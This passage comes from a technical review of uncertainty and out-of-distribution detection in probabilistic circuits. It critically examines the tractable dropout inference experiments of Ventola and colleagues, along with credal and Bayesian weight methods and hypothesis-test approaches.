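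Defenders of dropout reply that the rate shouldn't be fixed. In Gal and Ghahramani's interpretation, dropout approximates a posterior, which is the distribution over weights given the data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, analyses linear regression when the dropout probability is chosen by optimising this approximation. With unlimited data, the best probability is zero and the approximate posterior collapses to a single setting of the weights, as a posterior should. For deep networks, the objective contains a term that pushes the probability towards 0.5, but the strength of this term is proportional to the layer size divided by the number of training examples, so it weakens as data accumulate.

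The same chapter reports mixed results from choosing the rate in this way. In one experiment, a dropout probability of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout, although the network without dropout predicted the test data better. Repeating the experiment with a thousand times more data removed the conflict. One possible explanation in the chapter is that the dropout probability may be part of the model and not of the approximation to its posterior, which would change what optimising it means. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) later found more basic faults in a Bayesian reinterpretation of dropout, including priors for which the true posterior is undefined or behaves pathologically.

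The defence gives little support to tractable dropout inference (TDI) as Ventola and colleagues used it, because they set the dropout rate p by hand, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Tuning p would take little computation, since the formulas give the variance for any p in one pass. But at a sum node over fixed leaves, p affects the variance only through the factor p/q, which is the same for every input, so tuning it would correct the scale of the uncertainty without changing the ranking of inputs. In deeper circuits the ranking can shift somewhat, though it still depends only on shares.

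Experiments with neural networks support the objection. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted a wavy one-dimensional function to 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the data. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from an approximate posterior. Uncertainty under both Bayesian methods grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout variance stayed roughly constant everywhere. In two dimensions, with a circular hole in the training data, dropout variance was again the same inside the hole as outside, although dropout's errors inside the hole were large.

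Pooling dropout networks that started from different random weights brought the uncertainty closer to the Bayesian pattern, and pooling networks trained without dropout brought it closer still, so the useful signal came largely from disagreement between separately trained models. These are small regression problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method altogether would need more experiments. Dropout in a circuit also differs from dropout in their networks because its relative variance changes from input to input. But it has the same weakness in gaps, as the two Gaussians with means 0 and 10 show.

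### Weights that range over a set

A more direct way to represent doubt about a weight is to give it a range, as Mauá and colleagues did in *Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2017). *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) defines these models as ordinary sum-product networks in which each sum node's weights may vary within a closed, convex set of probability distributions, called a credal set.

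Mauá and colleagues first learned an ordinary circuit and then applied ε-contamination to obtain such sets. This method keeps a fraction 1 − ε of each learned weight and allows the remaining ε to be distributed in any way. If ε = 0.1, the first weight of the example circuit can lie anywhere between 0.54 and 0.64. With the two products as classes, the probability of class A at (1,0) then lies between 0.60 and 0.70, so the prediction is always A. If ε = 0.3, the probability lies between 0.48 and 0.77. Some of the allowed weights then make A more probable and others make B more probable, so the classifier leaves the class undetermined.

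The largest ε that leaves the prediction unchanged can serve as a score for each input. It is about 0.27 at (1,0) and 0.87 at (1,1), which fits the intuition that (1,1) is the easier case. The score at (1,1,1) is also 0.87, because the factor of 0.001 cancels again. Credal weights therefore help find fragile decisions, but they can miss unfamiliar inputs for the same reason as dropout.

Mauá and colleagues designed their method to identify fragile decisions. As Ventola and colleagues note, the 2018 follow-up, *Robustifying Sum-Product Networks*, deals with misclassified inputs from the training distribution when data are scarce. The 2017 experiments used images of digits, and the 2018 ones added benchmark classification tasks and predictions of the ages of stars. *Robustifying Sum-Product Networks* reported that the method separated reliable from unreliable classifications better than the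 ordinary class probabilities did. This is good evidence for the method's intended use, but we can infer little from it about inputs from outside the training distribution.

How cheap is inference with credal weights? Bounds on a likelihood take one pass. Under ε-contamination, the lower bound at a sum node is

(1 − ε) Σ w_i N_i + ε min N_i,

where each N_i is the lower bound of a child. The upper bound uses upper bounds and the maximum. This works even when branches share nodes, because the weights that minimise a shared node also help minimise all its parents. Comparing two classes is equally cheap if each class has its own separate sub-circuit, since one can set one class to its lower bound and the other to its upper bound.

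The difficulty arises when classes share sum nodes, as they do in a random tensorized sum-product network (RAT-SPN). The best case for one class may require a weight to be high while the worst case for another requires the same weight to be low. Computing the bounds separately still gives a valid range, but the range can be much too wide. Ventola and colleagues say that the 2018 method's inference routines are computationally demanding and do not preserve tractable, general inference.

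Later work looks for structures that avoid the problem. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) computes lower and upper probabilities separately for each yes/no label, and uses circuits structured for classification to cut inference time. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) addresses Bayesian networks with uncertain parameters, for which exact methods work well only on small networks or in special cases. It translates the task into a tractable problem on a circuit, which scales better and has formal guarantees.

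The modeler has to choose ε, like a dropout rate, so these sets don't automatically shrink as data grow. Other credal sets do, such as those from the imprecise Dirichlet model, a standard choice in statistics. It adds one imaginary observation that could belong to any child. If 12 of 20 observations come from the first product, its weight lies between 12/21 and 13/21, or 0.571 and 0.619. If 1,200 of 2,000 do, the weight lies between 0.5997 and 0.6002.

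### Weights that follow a distribution

Bayesian methods give the weights a probability distribution instead of a range. A common choice for a sum node is the Dirichlet distribution, whose strength n acts roughly like a number of observations. If its mean is the learned weights w_i, the relative variance at a sum node with fixed children is

Var[S] / E[S]² = (Σ r_i² / w_i − 1) / (n + 1).

The sum of squared shares appears again, with two changes. It is divided by n + 1, so the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and each term is divided by w_i, so the uncertainty also depends on which child dominates. Suppose the circuit has 10,000 observations. The relative variance is about 0.0001 if a child with weight 0.5 contributes nearly everything, but about 0.1 if a child with weight 0.001 does, because only about ten observations support that child. Dropout with p = 0.1 gives 0.111 in both cases.

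Here are the relative variances for the example circuit, first under dropout and then with an uncertain root weight:

| Input (X1, X2) | Root likelihood | Dropout, p = 0.1 | Uncertain weight, n = 20 | Uncertain weight, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.456 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.00025 |
| (0,0) | 0.236 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.00063 |
| (1,0) | 0.164 | 0.061 | 0.0007 | 0.000007 |
| (0,1) | 0.144 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.00015 |

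The two products have similar values at (1,0), so the weight has little effect there. Neither method ranks the inputs by rarity. A common factor such as X3 leaves all of these numbers unchanged.

Uncertainty about the leaves, by contrast, is greater at rare values. Suppose the circuit's estimate of 0.001 for P(X3=1) comes from 10,000 observations, about ten of them with X3 = 1. A beta distribution, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet, gives this leaf a relative variance of about 0.1 at X3 = 1 and about 0.0000001 at X3 = 0. Similarly, if a Gaussian leaf with standard deviation 1 has a mean estimated from 100 observations, its relative variance is about 0.01 at one standard deviation from the mean and 0.09 at three.

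TDI could use this by calculating its optional leaf variances from the training data. The result would then depend on how rare an input is and how much data the circuit was trained on, neither of which the switches can measure.

In *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2022), Cerutti and colleagues put beta distributions on the uncertain probabilities at the leaves. They propagate means and covariances through the circuit, and attach a second circuit to track how the uncertain quantities depend on each other.

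The covariances matter most for conditional probabilities. In the example circuit, p(X2=1 | X1=1) = 0.456 / 0.62 ≈ 0.74, and the numerator and denominator depend on the same root weight. With n = 20, a first-order calculation gives this conditional probability a standard deviation of 0.025. Treating the numerator and denominator as independent would give 0.144, nearly six times as large. The first-order calculation works better for uncertain weights than for dropout, because an estimated weight usually deviates only a little from its mean, while a dropout switch removes the whole edge.

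Cerutti and colleagues reported that their method estimated epistemic uncertainty better than the methods they compared it with, and that it needed modestly more computation than using fixed probabilities. The method answers conditional queries about yes/no variables in circuits built from logical knowledge bases. This setting is very different from photographs of house numbers, so the result doesn't show how well the method would detect foreign images.

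Bayesian methods can also treat a circuit's structure as uncertain. In *Bayesian Learning of Sum-Product Networks* (2019), Trapp, Peharz and colleagues placed prior distributions on the parameters and on how the nodes divide up the variables, and drew whole circuits from the posterior. In their density-estimation experiments, the sampled circuits often gave unseen test data a higher likelihood than circuits from greedy structure-learning methods did. The experiments did not test whether the circuits can recognise data unlike the training data.

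Averaging T sampled circuits is equivalent to joining them under a new sum node with equal weights. The resulting circuit is also smooth and decomposable, so its marginals and conditionals remain exact, though computing them takes T times as much computation. Disagreement among the samples gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This approach is closer to the pooled networks in the regression experiments than to dropout, but sampling the circuits takes much more work than turning on dropout in a finished circuit.

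But averaging doesn't necessarily make the labels less confident. If the weights of different sum nodes are independent under the posterior and the leaves are fixed, the average likelihood is exactly the likelihood of one circuit with the average weights. The probability of class A at (1,1) is then 0.947 whether the weight estimate comes from 20 observations or 20 million, and only the spread around that figure changes.

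### Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels is right, while OOD detection concerns whether the input comes from a different distribution from the training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may classify an aeroplane as a dog with certainty if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

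They demonstrate both kinds of mismatch with image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one valid label, so the classifiers were rightly uncertain about them. Using uncertainty to separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about images of striped textures, which were not part of their training, as about familiar photographs. Across 14 models, methods based on label uncertainty accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

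Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited training data, the posterior over the weights collapses and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this by giving the last layer of a network a distribution over its weights and training it to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a network with fixed weights.

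Osband objects that dropout variance doesn't shrink with more data, which makes it a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. The same property could help with OOD detection, because the variance wouldn't disappear as the training set grows. But it would also have to rise on unfamiliar inputs, and the dominance formula doesn't guarantee that.

The argument applies directly to how Ventola and colleagues score their circuits, since predictive entropy measures uncertainty about the label. Entropy can still be useful, because two quantities with different meanings can be strongly correlated on a given pair of datasets. The random forest described earlier detected foreign images well with entropy alone, but such a result may not carry over to another pair.

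A circuit also provides p(x), so its users can flag inputs with low density as well as those with uncertain labels. Li and colleagues object to this score too. Deciding whether x is foreign requires p(x | OOD) / p(x), the ratio of its density under the foreign distribution to its density under the familiar one, and p(x) alone does not determine that ratio. In their example, even a perfect density model is not the best detector. Familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign data one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Flagging inputs with a low density under the exact familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while flagging large values of x gives 0.92, because the foreign data lie mostly to one side.

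They found the same conflict in a Gaussian mixture fitted to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier. As they made the mixture's covariances less accurate, it fitted familiar data worse but detected unfamiliar data better. A Gaussian mixture is a shallow circuit with one sum node over Gaussian leaves, so this result is more relevant to probabilistic circuits than their experiments with flows and diffusion models, although they did not test deep circuits.

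Circuits could easily compute the missing ratio if someone supplied the second distribution. If a sum node combines a circuit for familiar data with a circuit for foreign data, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that an input is foreign, even when some pixels are missing. For example, if the alternative to the example circuit is two fair coins and the prior odds are equal, the probability that an input is foreign is 0.25 / 0.706 ≈ 0.35 at (1,1) and 0.25 / 0.394 ≈ 0.63 at (0,1). All four inputs are equally likely under the coins, so the probability that an input is foreign rises as its likelihood p(x) under the example circuit falls. Rejecting inputs with low p(x) is therefore the right rule when the alternative is uniform.

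In practice, nobody knows which distribution foreign inputs will come from, and training on examples of foreign inputs helps only if they resemble the ones that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of foreign images. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

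## Classification experiments on unfamiliar, rotated and corrupted images

Ventola and colleagues tested tractable dropout inference (TDI) on photographs from unfamiliar datasets, rotated digits and corrupted house numbers. In every test they measured the circuit's uncertainty by the entropy of its class probabilities, rather than by the likelihood p(x) used in the 2018 and 2020 experiments. Without TDI, the circuit was poor at detecting photographs from unfamiliar datasets. TDI improved detection considerably, but the published scores make the improvement look larger than it was, and a simple neural network with dropout scored higher on two of the three unfamiliar datasets.

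### Settings and training

All the circuits are random tensorized sum-product networks (RAT-SPNs) with the settings given earlier, D = R = 5 and S = I = 20. The circuit for SVHN house numbers has 1.65 million edges, and the circuit for MNIST digits has 1.42 million edges and 1.38 million trainable parameters. Ventola and colleagues trained each for 200 epochs with the Adam optimiser, a batch size of 200 and a learning rate of 0.001. They used standard values from the literature and did no extra tuning.

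Each leaf apparently had a trainable variance as well as a trainable mean, whereas Peharz and colleagues fixed all the variances at one in the original RAT-SPN experiments. A circuit for SVHN has 307,200 Gaussian leaves (3,072 pixel values × 20 leaf distributions × 5 repetitions), and the reported 614,000 leaf parameters amount to about two per leaf.

More importantly, all experiments used λ = 1, a detail given only in the supplement. In the RAT-SPN loss, that setting removes the likelihood term and leaves only the classification loss. The supplement confusingly describes λ = 1 as "maximizing the class conditional likelihood" of each image, which would literally mean fitting a density. But it also says that the aim was to assess circuits as "probabilistic discriminators", and Ventola and colleagues call the setting discriminative in their conference slides, so λ = 1 seems to have its usual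 meaning here.

If so, they trained their circuits like an ordinary neural classifier, and nothing in the loss kept p(x) close to the distribution of house numbers. Peharz and colleagues had instead used λ = 0.2 to train the circuit that became known for recognising unfamiliar data. The 2023 experiments thus refute the idea that a circuit's structure is enough to prevent overconfidence, but they don't show how overconfident a circuit becomes when its training rewards a good fit to the images.

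At λ = 1 the labels have all the weight, so the overconfidence cannot come from the tiny weight that joint likelihood gives to labels. One possible cause is the classification loss, which favours large differences between the weights of different classes.

### House numbers against objects and scenes

For the first experiment they trained on SVHN and then compared the entropies of SVHN test images with those of images from CIFAR-100, CINIC and LSUN. On LSUN scenes, Ventola and colleagues report enough figures to reconstruct three settings of an entropy detector:

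| Detector | Threshold | SVHN images flagged | LSUN images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain circuit | Chosen to accept 95% of SVHN | 5% | 24% |
| Plain circuit | 0.05 | 28.7% | 78.2% |
| Circuit with TDI | 0.6 | 13.2% | 89.8% |

They state the last two rows as errors, so the 78.2% and 89.8% are what remains after subtracting LSUN errors of 21.8% and 10.2%.

The plain circuit detects unfamiliar images poorly, though better than chance. The supplement describes its entropies for familiar and unfamiliar images as largely indistinguishable, which overstates the overlap for LSUN. At a threshold of 0.05, the circuit flags LSUN scenes more than two and a half times as often as the familiar house numbers. When the false-positive rate is lowered to 5%, it loses most of its ability to detect unfamiliar images.

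TDI is clearly better than the plain circuit on this pair of datasets. At a false-positive rate of 13.2%, TDI flags 89.8% of LSUN images, while the plain circuit must flag between 24% and 78.2%, since power can only rise as the false-positive rate rises. But TDI would produce many false alarms wherever foreign images are rare. If 10 images in 1,000 are foreign, a detector with these rates flags about 9 of them along with about 131 house numbers. Flagging some of those house numbers may be justified, since a circuit is often unsure about images that it mislabels.

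Ventola and colleagues do not report the AUROC, but the same three settings limit the values it can take. For the plain circuit it must lie between 0.61 and 0.91, and joining the known points with straight lines gives 0.76. For TDI the range is 0.78 to 0.99, and the same method gives 0.88. An increase from about 0.76 to 0.88 would be a good result, but it sounds much less dramatic than the published claim that TDI improves detection on LSUN by a factor of 2.7.

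### An area that equals average entropy

That factor comes from the "AUC" scores below, which cover only the foreign images. MCD is Monte Carlo dropout with 100 random runs per image. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain neural network with no special structure for images, and LeNet is an early convolutional network.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
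| Circuit with TDI | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit with MCD | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| MLP | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| MLP with MCD | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
| LeNet | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| LeNet with MCD | 43.4 | 92.9 | 29.5 |

Let H be the entropy of a foreign image, scaled so that its maximum is one. The share of images flagged at threshold t is the probability that H exceeds t, and for any quantity between 0 and 1,

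∫₀¹ P(H > t) dt = E[H].

The area is therefore simply the average entropy of the foreign images, as a percentage of the maximum. (The published curves run over thresholds from 0 to 1, while the entropy of ten classes can reach 2.3 nats, so Ventola and colleagues presumably rescaled it. If they didn't, the area is the average entropy with every value above 1 counted as 1.)

A classifier with maximum entropy on every image, house numbers included, would score 100 on all three datasets and be useless as a detector.

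The score also changes when the ranking of images stays the same. If we replace every scaled entropy with its fourth root, an entropy of 0.05 becomes 0.47 and every area goes up, but the ranking and therefore the AUROC are unchanged. This also affects the paper's argument about thresholds. Ventola and colleagues treat the plain circuit's best threshold, which is as low as 0.05, as a weakness, and they count it in TDI's favour that a threshold of 0.6 works well. With the fourth root, the plain circuit's best threshold would be 0.47, close to the middle of the range, and it would detect exactly as many foreign images as before.

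Low thresholds have a practical drawback, because if many images have entropies between 0 and 0.1, a small error in setting the threshold changes how the detector classifies many of them. But most users of such detectors set the threshold from a held-out sample of familiar images, so they can choose a value that suits the data.

If the figures are read as average entropies, the plain circuit's entropy on foreign images is about 30% of the maximum, or one bit, the same as a coin flip between two classes. It therefore cannot be certain about all of them. LeNet averages only 2.6% on LSUN, or less than 0.1 bits, which is clearly overconfident.

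### The comparison with neural networks

Ventola and colleagues include the MLP and LeNet for reference and say little about them. The circuits compare poorly. Without dropout, the MLP scores nearly twice as high as the plain circuit on all three datasets. The MLP with dropout beats TDI by 16 points on CIFAR-100 and by 30 on CINIC, and TDI is ahead only on LSUN, by 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100 and CINIC, TDI beats an MLP with no uncertainty method by only 8 or 9 points.

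These numbers don't establish that the MLP is the better detector, because a network with high average entropy on foreign images could be unsure about house numbers too. For circuits, the SVHN errors show whether this is the case at a few thresholds, but Ventola and colleagues give no such errors for the networks and no accuracy on SVHN. Still, the areas in the table can't be used as evidence that circuits with TDI outperform neural networks.

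The CINIC scores for the two networks with dropout look odd. CIFAR-100 and CINIC both consist of small photographs of objects, and in the other five rows their scores differ by about two points or less. In the two dropout rows they differ by 15 and 50 points. Dropout raises LeNet's score by 26.3 on CIFAR-100 and 26.9 on LSUN, but by 77.3 on CINIC. Ventola and colleagues don't comment on this. It could be a real effect, or it could come from one unusual training run or a difference in how they prepared the images, but we can't tell from a single value per cell. Without CINIC, the MLP with dropout and the circuit with TDI have one win each.

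### Formula against sampling, and a missing control

TDI scores 3 to 4 points lower than Monte Carlo dropout on the same architecture, while needing one pass instead of 100. This is the paper's best evidence that the formulas can replace sampling. But Ventola and colleagues give no running times, and one pass with exact covariances takes more computation than an ordinary pass.

Random sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. If the class probabilities were averaged over the runs, using only 100 runs would make the entropy slightly too low on average, so the true values for dropout would be a little higher than the table shows. The gap more likely comes from the approximate formula for class probabilities or from ignoring covariances.

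The gap is surprisingly small, given that the ratio formula failed for confident predictions in the test with two leaves. The close agreement on real images suggests that the circuits in these rows rarely made such extreme predictions.

The LSUN errors support the same conclusion. The plain circuit gives 21.8% of the LSUN scenes an entropy below 0.05, while TDI gives only 10.2% an entropy below 0.6. If both detectors used the same trained circuit, TDI must have raised the entropy of at least 11.6% of the scenes from below 0.05 to above 0.6.

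In the easiest case, the nine less likely classes share their probability equally. An entropy of 0.05 then corresponds to a top probability of about 0.984, and an entropy of 0.6 to about 0.66. To raise the entropy from 0.05 to 0.6, the formula would have to lower the top probability by about 21 times ε, where ε is the other classes' combined probability of 0.016. The theoretical limit for this circuit is about 25 times ε, which a circuit reaches only under extreme conditions. Corrections that large on more than a tenth of the scenes seem implausible.

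A simpler explanation is the possibility raised earlier, that Ventola and colleagues trained the TDI circuit with dropout and the plain circuit without it. Computing the TDI circuit's ordinary class probabilities with dropout switched off would help to separate the effect of this training from that of TDI itself. If the average entropy on LSUN were 70% of the maximum, most of the improvement would be due to the training. Neither the paper nor the supplement reports this test.

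### Rotated digits

In the rotated MNIST experiment, the entropy of both circuits rises as the angle increases from 0 to 90 degrees. With TDI, the entropy begins to rise at smaller angles and reaches higher values, and the standard deviation from the ratio formula also grows with the angle. TDI leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the class probabilities reflect the difficulty of the rotated digits somewhat better.

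The levels are low, however. In the version of the plot on the slides, the labels on the entropy axis stop at 0.20, while ten equally likely classes would have an entropy of 2.3 nats. Presumably the curve for TDI stays below 0.3 even at 90 degrees. An entropy is never smaller than the negative logarithm of the largest class probability, so if the average entropy is at most 0.3 nats, the average probability of the chosen class is at least e^−0.3, or 0.74. (If Ventola and colleagues scaled the entropy to a maximum of one here too, the figure is 0.50.)

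A classifier that has seen only upright digits usually gets far fewer than three quarters of sideways digits right. If that is true of this one, it remains overconfident at large angles even with TDI. A detector with the 0.6 threshold from the SVHN experiment would also accept at least half of the sideways digits, because their average is only 0.3. The right threshold evidently depends on the circuit and the data.

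The plots show averages over the whole test set, so they don't show how uncertainty varies between images. An average entropy of 0.2 could mean that the circuit has become slightly less certain about nearly every digit, or that it is very unsure about one digit in ten and certain about the rest. A user who wants to reject misread digits would much prefer the second case, especially if the uncertain digits were the ones the circuit misclassified. A curve of accuracy against the share of digits rejected would distinguish the two cases, but the paper doesn't include one.

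### Corrupted house numbers

The 15 corruptions in the third experiment, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 to test neural networks, fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather and light: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- other changes: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

With TDI, entropy increases with severity for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and Ventola and colleagues describe it as substantially larger than without TDI. The exceptions are zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, for which entropy does not rise much or steadily. Accuracy hardly falls under these three corruptions, and Ventola and colleagues argue that uncertainty is not warranted when the circuit's predictions are still correct.

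This is a fair defence if the goal is to know when to trust a label. Mild pixelation that leaves every digit readable shouldn't trigger an alarm. The defence is less convincing if the goal is to detect a change in the data, which is how they introduce the experiment. They say there that successful detection requires entropy to grow with severity, and by that standard the method fails on three of the 15 corruptions. Someone monitoring a camera for a failing lens would want to know about blur before it causes errors, and entropy is unsuitable for this because it measures doubt about the label.

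The circuit with TDI is at least about as accurate as the plain one throughout. Ventola and colleagues report a clear advantage under elastic transformation and Gaussian noise, which they take as a sign of robustness. They claim no such advantage for brightness and frost, the other two corruptions shown in the main paper.

The gain in accuracy is hard to attribute to TDI's formulas. Without the covariance between a class likelihood and the sum over all classes, TDI multiplies every class probability by the same factor, so the predicted label cannot change. With the covariance included, labels can change, but only for images about which the circuit was already unsure. At a dropout probability of 0.1, a class with an ordinary probability above 0.99 always remains the predicted class. Dropout during training, however, is a standard way to make a classifier less sensitive to noise. The gap in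 accuracy is therefore another reason to suspect that the two circuits were trained differently.

The slides label this experiment MNIST, while the paper and the supplement label it SVHN. The MNIST label is probably a mistake, because the supplement illustrates the corruptions with an SVHN image. The accuracy axis on the slides is labeled only up to 80%, which suggests that the circuit misclassifies a fair number of house numbers even on clean images.

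### Gaps in the design

All the results come from RAT-SPNs of one size. Ventola and colleagues didn't test hidden Chow-Liu trees or tree-shaped circuits, even though trees are the case in which TDI is both exact and computationally efficient for likelihoods.

The paper leaves density estimation for later work. A circuit trained to fit the images would provide two scores, p(x) and the entropy of the class probabilities, to compare with TDI's dropout variance on the same unfamiliar photographs. This comparison matters more than any other in the table, because likelihood was the original reason for expecting circuits to recognise unfamiliar data, and computing the likelihood takes no extra work. Without the comparison, a reader can't tell whether TDI is better than the simplest alternative.

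The dropout probability p was fixed at 0.1 or 0.2, with no results for other values. Ventola and colleagues write that a common low value seems to suffice, and they list the influence of p as the first question for future work. Testing more values would have been informative and taken little compute. A larger p raises the entropy of both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the area score increases only with the entropy of the unfamiliar ones.

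Neither the paper nor the supplement mentions repeated runs or gives error bars. The test sets contain thousands of images, so the choice of test images adds little uncertainty. The random seed could add much more, because it determines both how a RAT-SPN groups pixels and its starting weights. Differences of 3 or 4 points, such as the one between TDI and sampling, could plausibly fall within that variation, although TDI's gain of more than 30 points over the plain circuit probably doesn't.

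Finally, the experiment with foreign datasets used only house numbers (SVHN) as familiar data. A circuit trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN could behave quite differently, just as swapping the datasets changed the results of Nalisnick and colleagues.

### Dropout and newer neural-network methods

Monte Carlo dropout was the obvious method to imitate in 2023 because it was popular and easy to apply. Its position among neural-network methods has since weakened. In the regression experiments by Djupskås and colleagues, described earlier, it did worse than Bayesian networks and groups of separately trained networks. There seems to be no recent like-for-like test of dropout on unfamiliar images.

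Some recent work on unfamiliar images approximates a Bayesian posterior in other ways. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, gave every weight in a network its own Gaussian distribution, learned each mean and spread during training, and averaged the predictions of 500 networks drawn from these distributions. Unlike dropout, which uses one rate chosen by hand for all weights, this method lets the data influence how uncertain each weight is.

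They compared their networks with ordinary ones on small training sets of up to 5,000 images. In the first set of experiments, the familiar images were MNIST digits and the foreign ones came from four other collections, such as clothing and Japanese characters. In the second, the familiar images were CIFAR-10 photographs, and both kinds of network started from weights trained on ImageNet. The averages below are for 5,000 training images and cover the four foreign datasets in each set of experiments. The false-positive rate is the share of familiar images flagged as foreign when the detector catches 95% of foreign ones.

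| Score | AUROC, MNIST | False-positive rate, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | False-positive rate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 0.794 | 65.0% | 0.905 | 33.9% |
| Entropy, Bayesian network | 0.956 | 17.0% | 0.912 | 32.8% |
| Mutual information, Bayesian network | 0.953 | 17.5% | 0.687 | 50.0% |

On MNIST the Bayesian network does far better on entropy, although the two networks classify about equally well (97.9% and 97.0% correct). On CIFAR-10 this advantage almost disappears, possibly because both networks already had good features from ImageNet, which left less for the Bayesian method to add.

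Raina and Schmah didn't include dropout, so these numbers can't be used to rank it. Nor can they be compared with the areas for circuits, which measure something else. However, the evaluation properly includes both familiar and foreign images in the same score. The benefit of averaging over uncertain weights can vary a lot from one pair of datasets to another, so results from a circuit trained on SVHN alone may not generalise.

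Mutual information, the score in the last row, is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. It is the entropy of the average prediction (the predictive entropy) minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all 500 networks give two classes a probability of one half each, the predictive entropy is one bit, but so is the entropy of each individual prediction, so the mutual information is zero. If half of the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, the predictive entropy is still one bit, but the individual predictions have zero entropy, so the mutual information is one bit.

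In theory, this makes mutual information a better match than plain entropy for what Ventola and colleagues wanted to measure, but it did much worse on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah attribute the poor result to the simple Gaussian prior they used there.

Circuits could provide an approximate version at almost no cost. Expanding the entropy to second order around the mean class probabilities gives, in nats,

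mutual information ≈ ½ Σ Var[p(y | x)] / E[p(y | x)],

with the sum over the classes y. TDI already computes every quantity in this expression. The result would inherit the weakness of the ratio formula, whose variance vanishes for very confident predictions, so sampled dropout would still be needed to check it on the images where overconfidence is worst.

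## Statistical tests for single inputs and for batches

Entropy and likelihood rank inputs by how unfamiliar they look, but they don't provide a threshold for flagging an input. Ventola and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.05 suited one circuit and 0.6 another. A hypothesis test sets the threshold by a rule instead of trial and error. It uses the circuit's own samples to estimate how the score varies under the null hypothesis, then chooses the threshold that gives a set false alarm rate, usually 5%.

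If low scores are suspicious, an input's p-value is the probability that a random sample from the circuit scores as low or lower. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 then produces false alarms on at most 5% of the circuit's own samples.

With the root likelihood as the score, the p-values in the example circuit are 0.144 for (0,1), 0.308 for (1,0), 0.544 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1). A 5% test on single inputs therefore never flags anything, so its false-positive rate stays within the limit but its power is zero. An accurate p-value also doesn't make up for a bad score. For example, the featureless image at the mode of a Gaussian circuit has a p-value of 1.

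Because circuits are easy to sample from, approximate p-values can be computed for any score, including dropout variance. One draws 999 samples, counts the number k that score at least as low as the input, and takes (k + 1) / 1,000 as the p-value. Held-out real data can replace the samples, and the false-positive rate then applies to real familiar inputs.

### P-values from inside the circuit

*Membership Circuits* (Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of a circuit to compute exact p-values for many variables at once, without simulation. Bhumika K and colleagues describe the method as a test for single inputs that combines the p-values of individual nodes, from the bottom up, into one value at the root.

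The abstract claims formal guarantees on the hypothesis that an input belongs to the distribution, and mentions experiments on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It does not give the combination rule, the assumptions behind the guarantees, or any detection rates. The full paper does not appear to be public as of October 2026. ICML (2026) lists its authors in the programme of a one-day workshop on hypothesis testing in July, not in the main conference programme.

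The missing rule matters because p-values, unlike likelihoods, can't simply be multiplied at a product node. Suppose two of the node's children, which are independent, each have a p-value of 0.05. The product is 0.0025, but the chance of getting a product that small is about 0.017. Treating the product as a p-value would therefore raise far too many false alarms.

Averaging the children's p-values at a sum node can be even worse. Suppose 20 children have equal weights and generate very different inputs. Each sample fits only the child that produced it and has a p-value near zero under the other 19, so the average is at most about 0.05. A 5% test would flag practically every input. Taking the largest of the children's p-values keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level, though it can reduce the test's power.

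Wittelsbach and colleagues also claim that their method can detect when a learned circuit fits its dataset poorly. This would be useful, since a poor fit causes most of the false alarms in the batch test below.

### Comparing averages at many nodes

The most obvious test for a batch compares its average likelihood with the average for the circuit's own samples, but this test can't detect shifts that leave the average unchanged. For example, a source might always produce X2 = 1 and produce X1 = 1 about 54% of the time. The example circuit gives this source's outputs an average likelihood of 0.311, the same as for its own samples, even though X2 = 1 in only 60% of the circuit's samples.

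Bhumika K and colleagues therefore use the likelihoods at many nodes. They select m nodes and collect their values in a hierarchical likelihood vector,

L(x) = (p_1(x), …, p_m(x)),

where each p_n depends only on the variables in that node's scope. The hierarchical likelihood distance (HLD) between two distributions P and Q is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the average vectors:

d(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, with μ_P the average of L(x) under P.

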